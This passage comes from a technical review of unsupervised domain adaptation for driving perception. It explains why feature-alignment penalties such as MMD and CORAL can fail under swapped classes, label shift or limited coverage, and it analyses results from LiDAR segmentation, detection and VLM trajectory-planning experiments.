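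$\eta$ can grow even if every input keeps its label. Suppose a network gives distant posts and distant pedestrians the same feature vector. Pedestrians make up 10% of these objects in the simulator (the source) and 40% in the city (the target). The head classifies them all as posts, so it is wrong on 10% of them in the source and 40% in the target. The feature gap is zero and $\eta$ is 30 points. The relation between features and labels differs between the domains because the network merged inputs that have different labels.

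*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment itself causes errors. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 below 1.5. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct on both domains, so the joint error is zero.

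If the network adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gap is zero by any measure. But class 1 is the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any prediction at a given point is therefore wrong in one of the two domains, so the joint error rises from 0 to 100%.

### When pedestrians land on cyclists

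The same failure could occur with street scenes. A network could map source pedestrians to −1 and source cyclists to 1, but target pedestrians to 1 and target cyclists to −1. If the two classes are equally common in both domains, the domains have the same feature distribution, so every MMD and CORAL loss is zero. A head that makes no errors on the source would then misclassify every target object. The bound still holds, but its joint error term is 100%, so it doesn't limit the target error.

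The loss does not distinguish such a solution from the correct one, so whether training avoids it depends on the network's starting point and architecture. In an example adapted from Johansson and colleagues, two channels describe each object, one for its location and one for its shape. In the simulator, cyclists are always on the road and pedestrians always on the pavement. In the target city, pedestrians fill the road, which is closed to traffic, and cyclists use a path along the pavement. In both domains, half the objects are on the road.

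The correlation between the two channels has opposite signs in the two domains, so an alignment penalty on both channels is positive. The network can reduce the penalty to zero by dropping either channel. The target error is 0% if it keeps shape and 100% if it keeps location. Source error and feature gap are zero in both cases, and unlabelled scans from the city can't be used to choose between them. Zero source error and zero feature gap therefore don't guarantee a low target error, even when there is a feature that works in both domains and has the same distribution in both.

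### When one domain has more pedestrians

In the swapped example, pedestrians and cyclists were equally common in both domains. If class frequencies differ between domains, identical features cause errors even if no classes are swapped. Suppose each input is a crop, a small cut-out from a scan, and pedestrians appear in 2% of source crops and 20% of target crops.

If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the head must predict "pedestrian" equally often in both. Call this rate $p$. The source error is at least $|p - 2\%|$ and the target error at least $|20\% - p|$, so

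$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge 18 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If 2% of source crops and 20% of target crops contain a pedestrian, and the features are perfectly aligned, a head predicts pedestrians at the same rate in both domains. A head that is perfect on the source predicts a pedestrian in 2% of crops, so in 100 target crops it finds at most 2 of the 20 pedestrians. A head that predicts pedestrians in 20% of target crops raises false alarms in at least 18% of source crops. If the features are only approximately aligned, so that the prediction rates can differ by up to 5 percentage points, that minimum falls to 13%.

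Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2.$$

The result applies whenever the labels $Y$ differ at least as much between domains as the features $Z$ do. The distance $d_{JS}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof compares the true source labels with the predicted source labels, then the predicted source labels with the predicted target labels, and finally the predicted target labels with the true target labels. Predictions cannot differ more between domains than the features they are computed from, so if the features match, prediction errors must account for the whole difference in labels.

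This bound is looser than the one from the counting argument. For frequencies of 2% and 20% and identical features, it gives a minimum of 3.4 points, while the counting argument gives 18. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest possible. In their example, where the joint error is 100%, it gives zero.

They also go further than the lower bound supports by concluding that, when class frequencies differ significantly, aligning the features and reducing the source error will only increase the target error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) likewise calls methods of this type "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ this way. But an increase in the minimum possible error does not mean that the actual error increases. A network that gets 30% of target crops wrong because of fog can still improve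 through alignment, even if its error can never fall below 18%.

Zhao and colleagues tested their prediction by applying adversarial alignment to three collections of digit images with different class frequencies. On all four source-target pairs, target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), the decline was more apparent when the frequencies differed more. This fits the theory, although long adversarial training might also reduce accuracy for other reasons.

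### Alignment can be stricter than necessary

Johansson and colleagues object to equal distributions as a goal. If each input has the same label in both domains and everything in the target also occurs in the source, a model can in principle learn the target from source labels, however different the frequencies are. Success depends on this coverage, or "support", which a feature gap doesn't measure.

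In one example problem, the source covers the whole target but with different frequencies. In another, part of the target lies where the source has almost no data. MMD is smaller for the second problem, although only the first can be solved without further assumptions.

They also trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and removed more and more digits from the target, which otherwise contained the same kind of images. A model trained only on the source should do well on such a target, but adversarial alignment did steadily worse as they removed digits. When the target images instead had photographs behind the digits, alignment helped when few digits were missing, but eventually did no better than the source-only model.

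They then kept the aligned features fixed and trained a new head on target labels. The new head was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target. The features still contained the information needed to separate the digits, so most of the errors came from applying the source head to them. This failure is more like the example of the swapped pedestrians and cyclists than the one where posts and pedestrians share one vector.

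To prevent the second kind of failure, Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping the features close to invertible, for example by also training the network to reconstruct its input. If the features are fully invertible and the same input has the same label in both domains, $\eta$ is zero. But invertible features cannot make the source cover more of the target than it already did in the original inputs, and increasing that coverage is one of the main reasons for learning new features.

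### No algorithm can avoid the problem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examine three assumptions: the domain distance is small, the joint error is small, and every input has the same label in both domains (the covariate shift assumption). They prove that if only covariate shift and one of the other two hold, no algorithm can guarantee a low target error using unlabelled target data. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a problem that meets both assumptions but gives the algorithm a target error of at least 50%, with a probability of at least one half.

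The joint error can be large even when the domain distance is small. In a simple example with 200 points on a line, the source contains every second point, all of class 0, and the target contains the points in between, all of class 1. The classifiers in $H$ assign class 1 below some threshold and class 0 above it. Two of these classifiers disagree only on an interval. The numbers of source and target points in any interval differ by at most one, and each domain has 100 points, so half the domain distance is 1%. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because no point occurs in both domains, but the joint error is 99%.

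An algorithm would receive the same data whether all target points belonged to class 0 or all belonged to class 1. Any prediction that is right under one labelling is wrong under the other, so the algorithm's target error rates under the two labellings sum to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

The example with 200 points also shows that another result is missing a condition. Zhao and colleagues give an upper bound on the target error in which the average difference between the two domains' labelling functions replaces the joint error. Under covariate shift that difference is zero, so a low source error and a small domain distance would be enough for a low target error. In the example, the domains share a labelling function, the distance is 1% and a classifier that always predicts class 0 has no source error, yet its target error is 100%. For the bound to hold, $H$ must also contain the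 true labelling function, which here switches class at every point. Including it would raise the distance to 100%.

Weighting source examples to resemble the target doesn't remove the difficulty either. In another example from the impossibility paper, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one choice of numbers, those between 0.7 and 0.9 belong to class 0 and the rest to class 1. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold for the unweighted source is 0.7, which puts every target input in class 0. Weighting the source moves the threshold to 1, which puts them all in class 1. This reduces the error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are 1 but does the reverse if they are 0, and the available data are the same in both cases.

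These are worst cases, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that domain adaptation works in practice. Real labels rarely alternate from one point to the next. Unlabelled target data also provably help under some assumptions. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* describes settings in which most of the required data can be unlabelled, so that no more source labels are needed than in ordinary learning. But the total sample must still grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, and the number of possible LiDAR scans is enormous.

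### What CORAL can and cannot bound

The domain distance itself can also be large when the CORAL loss is zero. For centred features, CORAL is MMD with the kernel $(x\cdot y)^2$, whose functions all have the form $z^\top M z$ for some matrix $M$. The bound with $B\cdot\mathrm{MMD}$ therefore holds for CORAL only if the loss in the bound is a function of this form, plus any constant.

Matching covariances is almost enough when a linear head predicts a number, such as the length of a car, from centred features $z$. The squared difference between the predictions of two such heads with weights $w$ and $w'$ is $((w-w')\cdot z)^2$, which is quadratic in $z$. Its average can therefore differ between the domains by at most $\lVert w-w'\rVert^2\,\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F$, which shrinks as the covariances get closer.

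Classification has no such guarantee. Take the source features {−1, −1, 2} and the target features {1, 1, −2}, for which the CORAL loss is zero. Let the vectors at −1 and 1 be background and those at 2 and −2 be cars. A head with its threshold at 0.5, halfway between the source classes, classifies every source vector correctly and every target vector incorrectly. The rule "car if $|z|$ exceeds 1.5" is correct in both domains, so if $H$ contains it, the joint error is zero. The head and this rule agree on every source vector and disagree on every target vector, so half the domain distance is 100%.

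The target error thus enters the bound through a different term than it does with swapped classes or different class frequencies:

| Example | Source error | Alignment penalty | Half the domain distance | Joint error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and cyclists swapped | 0% | MMD and CORAL both 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pedestrians in 2% and 20% of crops, identical features | 0% | MMD and CORAL both 0 | 0% | at least 18% | at least 18% |
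| {−1, −1, 2} and {1, 1, −2} | 0% | CORAL 0, Gaussian MMD² 0.461 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A Gaussian MMD would detect the difference in the last row. It is no better than CORAL in the other two.

### Aligning each class separately

Class-wise MMD computes a separate discrepancy for each class, comparing pedestrians with pedestrians and cyclists with cyclists, and adds them up. This sum would be large for the swapped example if it used true target labels. When those are unavailable, it has to use the head's predictions, which are wrong for every target object in this example. The target objects classified as pedestrians have exactly the same feature distribution as the source pedestrians, and the same is true for cyclists, so the class-wise penalty is also zero.

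Class-wise alignment can fail even under a simple shift. Suppose source pedestrians have a feature value of 0 and source cyclists a value of 1, in equal numbers, with the decision threshold at 0.5. If all target features move up by 0.3, every prediction remains correct and class-wise alignment can undo the shift. If they move up by 0.6, pedestrians end up at 0.6 and the head classifies every object as a cyclist. These predicted cyclists average 1.1, so the class-wise penalty corrects only 0.1 of the shift, whereas matching the overall means would correct the full 0.6. This is a good reason to combine the two penalties, as many class-wise methods do.

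Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation with deep network based on discriminative class-wise MMD*, warn that labels taken directly from the source classifier may be strongly biased. Their method first computes an average target feature vector for each class, weighting every input by its predicted probability of belonging to that class. It then assigns each input to the nearest average, recomputes the averages and repeats the assignment. This can correct scattered mistakes if target inputs of the same class form a cluster, but it can't correct a whole cluster that starts with the wrong label.

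Lin and colleagues also address a side effect of MMD. For a given class, the squared distance between the source and target means equals the total spread of the pooled features minus the spread within each domain, when each is suitably scaled. A network can therefore reduce the distance by shrinking the total spread, but it can also do so by spreading out each domain's pedestrians, which makes them harder to separate from cyclists. To discourage this, their method gives the within-domain spread its own weight in the loss.

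### Correcting the class frequencies

If pedestrians appear in 2% of source crops and 20% of target crops, one can reweight the source to match. Source crops with a pedestrian get a weight of 10, and the others get 80/98, or about 0.82. The weighted source then contains 20% pedestrians, and making its feature distribution identical to the target's no longer makes any errors unavoidable.

Computing the weights requires the target frequencies, which one can estimate from the head's predictions. Suppose the head detects 80% of pedestrians on held-out source crops and wrongly predicts a pedestrian in 1% of the others. If it predicts a pedestrian in 16.8% of target crops, the pedestrian frequency $\pi$ must satisfy $0.8\pi + 0.01(1-\pi) = 0.168$, so $\pi$ is 20%.

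This correction works only if the head detects pedestrians and raises false alarms at the same rates in both domains. If pedestrians appear in 2% of target crops but rain raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the head predicts a pedestrian in 6.5% of them. The same equation then gives a frequency of 7%, more than three times the true value. The correction therefore requires each class to have similar features in both domains already, which is what the alignment was supposed to achieve. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* lists as an open problem when label distributions can be aligned without target labels. Swapped classes also remain undetected, because their frequencies are equal and all the weights are 1.

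### Relaxing the match

The coverage argument is a reason to use a weaker penalty. Johansson and colleagues propose penalising only regions where target features are common and source features are much rarer. Target pedestrians can then be ten times as frequent as source pedestrians without penalty, as long as the features of both fall in the same region.

The bound for this case has three parts. Where the source has enough data, it weights the source loss by the ratio of target to source density. Elsewhere, it uses the worst possible loss. The third part, $\eta$, is needed because relaxed alignment also depends on features having the same labels in both domains. If the classes are swapped, the target features still lie exactly where the source features do, so a relaxed penalty is zero even though the labels don't match.

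The right tolerance depends on the class frequencies, which are unknown. Take the example where pedestrians appear in 2% of source crops and 20% of target crops. If the tolerance allows target features to be up to ten times as frequent as source features, a classifier head can still make no errors. If it allows only a factor of five, a head that is perfect on the source can predict pedestrians in at most 10% of target crops, so it misses at least half of them. A very large tolerance avoids these forced errors but leaves more of the harmful gap in place. Training also needs an approximation, because a rule that only tests whether the density is above or below a limit provides no useful gradient.

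### Adding a few target labels

Target labels are the only remedy here that does not rest on an assumption about how labels relate to features. *A theory of learning from different domains* analyses training that minimises a mixture of the two error rates, $\alpha\varepsilon_T + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon_S$. For any classifier in $H$, this mixture differs from the true target error by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\big(\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H} + e^*\big).$$

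If half the domain distance is 5 points and the joint error is 20 points, the weighted error can differ from the target error by up to 25 points when all the weight is on source labels. Putting 80% of the weight on target labels reduces this limit to 5 points. But with only a few labelled target examples, the training error on them may be far from the true error. On a sentiment classification task, an intermediate weight worked better than using only source labels, only target labels or equal weights for all examples.

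A small labelled set can also expose a failure that the alignment penalty misses. In the swapped example, the network would misclassify the first labelled pedestrian. If a network classifies ten randomly chosen target crops correctly, its target error is below about 26% with 95% confidence, without any assumption about the joint error. But random sampling is inefficient for rare classes. If pedestrians appear in 2% of crops, only about six of 300 labelled crops will contain one.

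*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to driving models that an operator adapts to a particular vehicle. As the number of labelled local samples grows, the best mixture gives less weight to the domain distance. In the paper's experiments, local data closed 75% of a gap in the stability of the models' plans, but small amounts of it made the models more sensitive to disturbances in the images.

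They distinguish this kind of gap from one that no amount of data can close because the vehicle's sensors do not capture the information a decision needs. In 79.7% of frames recorded during turns, a moderately cropped camera image left out the point the vehicle would reach two seconds later. An alignment penalty could still reach zero if the network learned to ignore the same part of the view in the source domain. The features would then match because both domains had lost the same information, and the joint error would be higher than before.

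## Experiments on driving data

Alignment can fail in the ways the theory describes, and only tests on labelled target data can measure how often it does. Most driving studies score these tests in one of two ways.

### How the studies score accuracy

For segmentation, the usual score is intersection over union (IoU). If $P_c$ is the set of points that the network assigns to class $c$ and $G_c$ is the set that really belongs to it, then

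$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{|P_c\cap G_c|}{|P_c\cup G_c|}.$$

Suppose a scan holds 100 car points, and the network labels 120 points as car, 80 of them correctly. The union has 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 points, so the IoU is 80/140, or 57%. Missed points and points wrongly labeled as car both lower it. A network that labeled every point as background would get most points in a street scene right, but its IoU for cars would be zero. Mean IoU averages over the classes, so pedestrians count as much as road.

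In detection, IoU measures the overlap of two boxes, and a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled box reaches a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7. Average precision then ranks all predicted boxes by confidence. At each place in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found so far. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall, with zero for levels that the detector never reaches. For example, let there be four labelled cars, and let the detector output four boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. It finds the first two cars at a precision of 1, the third at 3/4, and the last one never. The average is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 69%. (Evaluation toolkits differ in which levels of recall they sample.)

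The IoU threshold can change the outcome of a comparison. In a bird's-eye view, a car is a rectangle of about 4.5 by 1.8 metres. If a predicted box has the right size and heading but lies a distance $d$ too far forward, its IoU is $(4.5-d)/(4.5+d)$. The box passes a threshold of 0.5 if $d$ is at most 1.5 metres, and a threshold of 0.7 if $d$ is at most 0.8 metres. For a sideways error, the limits are 0.6 and 0.3 metres.

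### How much of SqueezeSegV2's gain came from alignment

Wu and colleagues summarise their adaptation from GTA-V to KITTI as a near doubling of accuracy, from 29.0% to 57.4%. Both figures are IoU for cars alone, and the second comes from a pipeline of four changes. One of them is the log-Euclidean variant of CORAL, applied to the network's outputs with a weight of 10. The starting point is SqueezeSeg, their earlier network. They added the changes one at a time and tested each version on 2,791 real scans (the starting figure here is 30.0% because the 29.0% comes from an older simulated dataset):

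| Training set-up | Car IoU | Gain | Pedestrian IoU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scans, no adaptation | 30.0 | – | 2.1 | – |
| + predicted intensity | 42.0 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| + CORAL | 48.2 | 6.2 | 18.2 | 1.5 |
| + recalibrated batch normalisation | 50.3 | 2.1 | 18.6 | 0.4 |
| + context aggregation module | 57.4 | 7.1 | 23.5 | 4.9 |

CORAL accounts for 6.2 of the 27.4 points gained on cars (23%) and 1.5 of the 21.4 points gained on pedestrians (7%). Filling in the missing intensity channel contributed far more to the gains in both classes. CORAL's small gain on pedestrians is to be expected, since its penalty weights every position equally and pedestrians fill very few positions.

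The context aggregation module changes the network itself, taking the maximum over a large neighbourhood in the early layers so that a few missing points matter less. It also helps without a change of domain, adding 2.0 points for cars and 5.0 for pedestrians when Wu and colleagues trained on real scans. When they trained on simulated scans, it added 7.1 points for cars. This much larger gain supports their view that the holes in real scans cause a good part of the gap.

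These shares depend on the order of the steps. If the module had come first, the holes would have disturbed the features less, and CORAL might have had less to correct. Recalibration also needs batch normalisation, which the original SqueezeSeg did not have. The table does not show when batch normalisation was added, so some of the gain credited to an earlier step may belong to it. The effect could be large, because on real training data batch normalisation raised car IoU by 7.0 points and lowered pedestrian IoU by 6.6. All figures are single results without error bars.

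Even with the full pipeline, the adapted network scored clearly below the same network trained on labelled KITTI scans, which reached 73.2% for cars and 27.8% for pedestrians. Wu and colleagues point out that their adapted network slightly outperformed a SqueezeSeg trained on real scans (57.1%). However, that older network had no intensity channel.

### Recalibrating batch normalisation

A batch-normalisation layer subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch and keeps running averages of them. After training, it uses these averages, which come from the training data.

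If the target data have different statistics, the stored values are wrong. Suppose a channel has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the source, and mean 9 and standard deviation 4 in the target. A target value of 13 is one standard deviation above the target mean, but the layer outputs (13 − 5)/2 = 4, a value it would almost never have produced in training.

To correct this, Wu and colleagues run unlabelled real scans through the first layer of the trained network, compute the mean and variance of each channel, and replace the stored values with these. They pass the renormalised output to the second layer, do the same there, and continue through the last layer. They call the procedure progressive domain calibration.

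Updating the statistics layer by layer, in order, keeps later layers from storing outdated means. Suppose the next layer multiplies the channel by 3. With the old statistics, the first layer's target output has mean (9 − 5)/2 = 2, so the second layer's output has mean 6, and collecting all the statistics in a single pass would store 6 for the second layer. But once the first layer uses its new statistics, both layers' outputs have mean 0, and subtracting 6 creates a shift that was not there before.

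Recalibration matches the mean and variance of each channel. It therefore corrects the shift in the mean, which CORAL ignores, and the diagonal of the covariance matrix, but not the correlations between channels. It has no weight to tune, requires no gradient and no longer needs the source data. Label shift also affects it, because a channel that responds to pedestrians has a higher mean in a city with more of them.

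Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *ePointDA* that recalibration depends heavily on a representative sample of real scans, which is hard to collect and whose statistics change as new data arrive. They instead use instance normalisation, which normalises each channel by its mean and standard deviation within a single scan, so no stored statistics can go out of date.

### Correcting the scans before the features

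The largest improvement in the SqueezeSegV2 table came from changing the input data, and later work on LiDAR extended this approach. Zhao and colleagues added realistic holes to simulated scans. They first trained an image-translation network to fill the holes in real scans. They then trained a second network to predict where holes occur, using the filled scans and records of where their holes had been. The second network removes points from the simulated scans that a real scanner would probably have missed.

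They also replaced CORAL with the higher-order moment loss of Chen and colleagues, for the reason Chen and colleagues had given. In a LiDAR image, unlike a photograph, the distribution of values varies greatly with position, and it also differs between simulated and real scans. They therefore had the network weight positions by an attention map computed from already aligned features.

With all these changes, car IoU on KITTI rose to 66.2%, compared with 57.4% for SqueezeSegV2 and 29.6% without adaptation. The 8.8-point gain over SqueezeSegV2 reflects all the changes combined, so it is only weak evidence that matching higher moments works better than matching covariances.

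A result from Zhao and colleagues makes the SqueezeSegV2 table harder to interpret. They gave their network only the coordinates of each point, and report that adding distance or predicted intensity did not improve adaptation, although predicted intensity had given Wu and colleagues their largest gain. A step's gain evidently depends on the rest of the pipeline, so the 6.2 points for CORAL may not carry over to another network either.

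Differences between real scanners respond to simple corrections too. In *Domain Adaptation in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation by Aligning Class Distributions*, Alonso, Riazuelo and colleagues (2020) trained on SemanticKITTI, recorded with a 64-beam scanner on a car, and tested on three datasets from scanners with fewer beams. One of these scanners was on a small ground robot, much closer to the ground. They shifted the training scans by random distances of up to five metres, dropped beams until both domains had the same number, and in two cases gave the network only the positions of points relative to their neighbours. After that, they added two loss terms on unlabelled target scans. The figures are mean IoU in per cent, and each column adds one step to those on its left:

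| Target data | No adaptation | Random shifts | Equal beam counts | Relative positions | Losses on target scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 16 beams | 15.9 | 27.0 | 42.0 | 47.1 | 52.5 |
| Paris-Lille-3D, 32 beams | 19.2 | 30.1 | 35.4 | not used | 42.7 |
| SemanticPOSS, 40 beams | 14.0 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 21.8 | 27.0 |

The changes to the input added 31.2, 16.2 and 7.8 points, and the two losses together added 5.4, 7.3 and 5.2. Matching the number of beams helped most where the scanners differed most.

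The first loss rewards confident predictions on the target, and the second pushes the predicted class frequencies towards those of the source. Neither is MMD or CORAL, but both are used in training in the same way as an alignment penalty, and their gains are of the same size as CORAL's 6.2 points for cars. The second loss assumes that class frequencies hardly differ between cities, which is not true under label shift. It added 0.8 to 2.2 points on these datasets.

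A method can both correct the scans and align the features. According to Zhang and colleagues, Langer and colleagues (2020) generated semi-synthetic scans from the labelled source data to stand in for target scans, and applied correlation alignment between these and real target scans. The alignment penalty then only has to reduce the differences that remain after the conversion.

### More cars found, but placed less exactly

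Zhang and colleagues wanted their PointPillars detector to propose boxes on scans from their company's shuttle, so that human annotators would only have to correct the boxes. They trained it on 12,646 labelled CARLA scans and about 500 unlabelled scans from the shuttle. The small test set had 223 labelled scans from four continuous recordings.

| Score on real scans | Without CORAL | With CORAL |
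|---|---|---|
| Cars from above, overlap 0.5 | 8.82 | 12.56 |
| Cars from above, overlap 0.7 | 6.06 | 4.54 |
| Cars, orientation similarity | 36.77 | 56.76 |
| Pedestrians from above, overlap 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Pedestrians from above, overlap 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pedestrians, orientation similarity | 10.88 | 12.40 |

The first two rows conflict on whether the penalty helped, and the orientation scores may help explain why. To compute them, KITTI's evaluation toolkit matches boxes by their overlap in the camera image and weights each match by how well its heading agrees with the label. The orientation score therefore cannot exceed average precision in the image, which must have been at least 56.76 for cars with the penalty. So the detector was finding many cars and mostly getting their direction right, but it was getting their position on the ground wrong.

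An error in distance reduces the overlap between the predicted and true boxes less in the image than in the view from above. If a car is 20 metres ahead and the predicted box is 1.5 metres too far away, the box looks about 7% smaller in each direction and still overlaps the true one by about 0.87. From above, the same error gives an overlap of 0.5. Judging by the table, CORAL most likely helped the network recognise cars in real scans but did not help it place them, and may have made placement slightly worse. Recognition can benefit from features that look alike in both domains, but placement needs exact geometry, which the detector learns only from simulated boxes.

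The boxes in the simulated data were faulty. Zhang and colleagues found that up to 20–30% of the points on a moving car could lie outside its labelled box, probably because the simulator delivers whole frames while a real scanner records a continuous stream. If the points are spread evenly along the car, a box that misses a quarter of them is about 1.1 metres off and has an overlap of 0.6 with the correct box. A detector that reproduced this error on real cars would pass at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.7. An alignment penalty cannot correct this error, because it comes from the source labels.

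The drop from 6.06 to 4.54 could also be due to chance. Consecutive scans in a recording show mostly the same cars, so the 223 scans contain far fewer than 223 independent cases. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions with different weights and batch sizes, and do not say which one the table describes.

Pedestrian detection scores in the bird's-eye view stayed near zero in every version. Seen from above, a person takes up a square perhaps 0.6 metres wide, so a predicted box reaches an overlap of 0.5 only if it is within 0.2 metres of the true position, which is less than the width of one grid cell. At an overlap threshold of 0.25, the limit is 0.36 metres. The real scans also had about 30% fewer points than the simulated ones, which hurts detection most for objects that have few points to begin with. The simulator did not model this loss, and the LiDAR results above suggest that modelling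 it would have been a better first step than adding the penalty.

### Matched covariances and worse segmentation

The *BhopalMLS* experiment with closed-form CORAL isolates the effect of alignment better than the others. It starts from two large pretrained point-cloud networks, Concerto and Utonia, fine-tuned on labelled scans from Bhopal in India and tested on Paris-Lille-3D in France. With all layers but the last frozen, *BhopalMLS* compares three versions of that last layer by mean IoU over 11 classes:

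| Final layer | Concerto | Utonia |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from fine-tuning | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| New linear layer, source features as they are | 44.3 | 53.1 |
| New linear layer, source features after CORAL | 41.2 | 47.2 |

Training a new final layer on a subsample of the points already lowered the score by 4.6 points for Concerto and 2.6 for Utonia. In the fair comparison, between the last two rows, which differ only in the alignment, CORAL lowered the score by 3.0 points for Concerto and 5.9 for Utonia, even though the covariances matched almost exactly.

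In Bhopal, a surveyor carried the scanner through market lanes at walking pace or rode with it on a slow two-wheeler, and software merged the returns into one dense map without separate frames. The French scans come from a vehicle. The platforms therefore differ more than two cars would, and the result applies less to a carmaker who replaces one roof-mounted scanner with another.

*BhopalMLS* attributes the drop in IoU to differences specific to each class. The market has dense wires, poles and narrow fences, while road, ground, vegetation and buildings dominate the French street, and the point densities of the classes differ accordingly. One linear map for all features cannot undo changes that differ by class. The paper does not test this explanation separately, but the drops were very uneven across classes. For Utonia, the IoU of people and animals fell from 59.4% to 32.5%, while that of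 vehicles fell only from 90.5% to 88.2%. People and animals account for 2.4 of the 5.9 points lost.

A difference in class frequencies is enough to produce such a loss. For example, a single feature might be 0 for background and 1 for people in both domains, with people making up 2% of the source and 20% of the target. The feature's standard deviation is then 0.14 in the source and 0.4 in the target. Closed-form CORAL multiplies the source feature by 0.4/0.14, or about 2.86, to match the target's standard deviation. A classifier trained on the result puts its threshold halfway between 0 and 2.86, at 1.43. People in the target still have the value 1, so the classifier misses all of them. Without CORAL, the threshold would be 0.5 and the classifier would make no errors.

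*BhopalMLS* also tested which objects the source labels need to cover. It fine-tuned the same networks on subsets with equal numbers of labelled points, about a quarter of the full training set. One subset kept only the labels of each class's most common subtype, which for vehicles was the two-wheeler. Utonia's mean IoU on three other datasets was 13.0 points lower with this subset than with a random one, and its vehicle IoU fell from 84–97% to 4–14%. When cars were labelled instead of two-wheelers, vehicle IoU recovered to 70–95%, with fewer than half as many labelled vehicle points.

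This is the coverage problem that Johansson and colleagues described, in real street data. The labelled source has to include objects like those in the target, and a small gap between source and target features does not make up for missing ones. On this evidence, labelling a few more vehicle types would help more than using a better alignment penalty.

### Planning a path in a new city

The camera results in the discussion of feature maps provide little evidence about MMD or CORAL on the road, because Zheng and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues aligned their street-scene detectors adversarially, and the MMD detector of Barberena and colleagues inspected metal parts. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested MMD directly on driving images in *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*. They fine-tuned three vision-language models, which process images and text together, to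 predict a car's position at six moments over the next three seconds from front-camera images. The models had 1.6 to 3 billion parameters. They learned from drives in Boston or Pittsburgh and then planned in Singapore or Miami.

The main score is the average distance between the predicted and the actual positions, so lower is better. Several of the methods use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights as they are and trains small additional matrices. "LoRA" in the table means further training on source labels alone, and "LoRA + MMD" adds a penalty on every layer. "MMD only" applies the penalty to every layer without any training on the task. The selective method is their own. Errors are in metres on the target city, averaged over five training runs:

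| Model and target city | No adaptation | LoRA | LoRA + MMD | MMD only | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL, Singapore | 4.510 | 4.275 | 4.284 | 9.657 | 4.251 |
| Qwen2-VL, Singapore | 5.020 | 4.730 | 4.760 | 10.156 | 4.634 |
| PaliGemma2, Singapore | 4.450 | 4.620 | 4.650 | 10.054 | 4.190 |
| LFM2-VL, Miami | 5.120 | 4.770 | 4.800 | 10.270 | 4.420 |
| Qwen2-VL, Miami | 4.953 | 5.150 | 5.180 | 10.179 | 4.983 |
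| PaliGemma2, Miami | 4.715 | 4.700 | 4.730 | 8.349 | 4.507 |

With MMD alone, the error roughly doubled in every setting. MMD still had the best score in all six on the measure that Cui and colleagues treat as primary for domain adaptation, the target error minus the source error. This difference shrinks when the source error rises more than the target error. For LFM2-VL in Singapore, it fell from 2.55 to 1.65 metres, but the error in Boston must have grown from about 2.0 to 8.0 metres, leaving the model almost equally bad in both cities. Cui and colleagues mark these results as a collapse and leave them out of their ranking.

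This looks like the trivial solution, in which a network satisfies the penalty by discarding information because no task loss prevents it. However, the selective method also trains PaliGemma2 with MMD alone, on 25 of the model's 26 layers, and it produced the lowest error in Singapore, which complicates that explanation. Unlike the failed baseline, the selective method changes only small matrices in the attention layers and compares averaged image features. Limiting how far the penalty can move a network may protect it as effectively as a task loss does.

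LoRA with MMD had a higher error than LoRA alone in all six settings, but only by 1 to 3 centimetres on errors of more than 4 metres. In five of the six, the increase was exactly 0.030 metres, which is odd for averages over separate training runs. It is safest to conclude that the MMD penalty brought no benefit in these settings.

The selective method chooses where to apply MMD by testing the trained model's layers. Cui and colleagues pair each target scene with a source scene that has a similar speed and a similar distance to the car ahead. At one layer, they replace the target's image features with those from the source scene, run the rest of the model, and measure how far the predicted path moves. They apply the MMD penalty to layers where the path moves a lot. They repeat the test with text features to choose which layers get LoRA, and freeze the rest. In LFM2-VL, only the first two of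 16 layers receive the penalty.

Swapping features shows whether a difference in features affects the model's output, which a feature gap alone does not show. In each of the three models, a simple classifier could tell the cities apart from the features of any layer with over 95% accuracy, so separability did not show which layers mattered. Swapping features does not show whether the output becomes more accurate.

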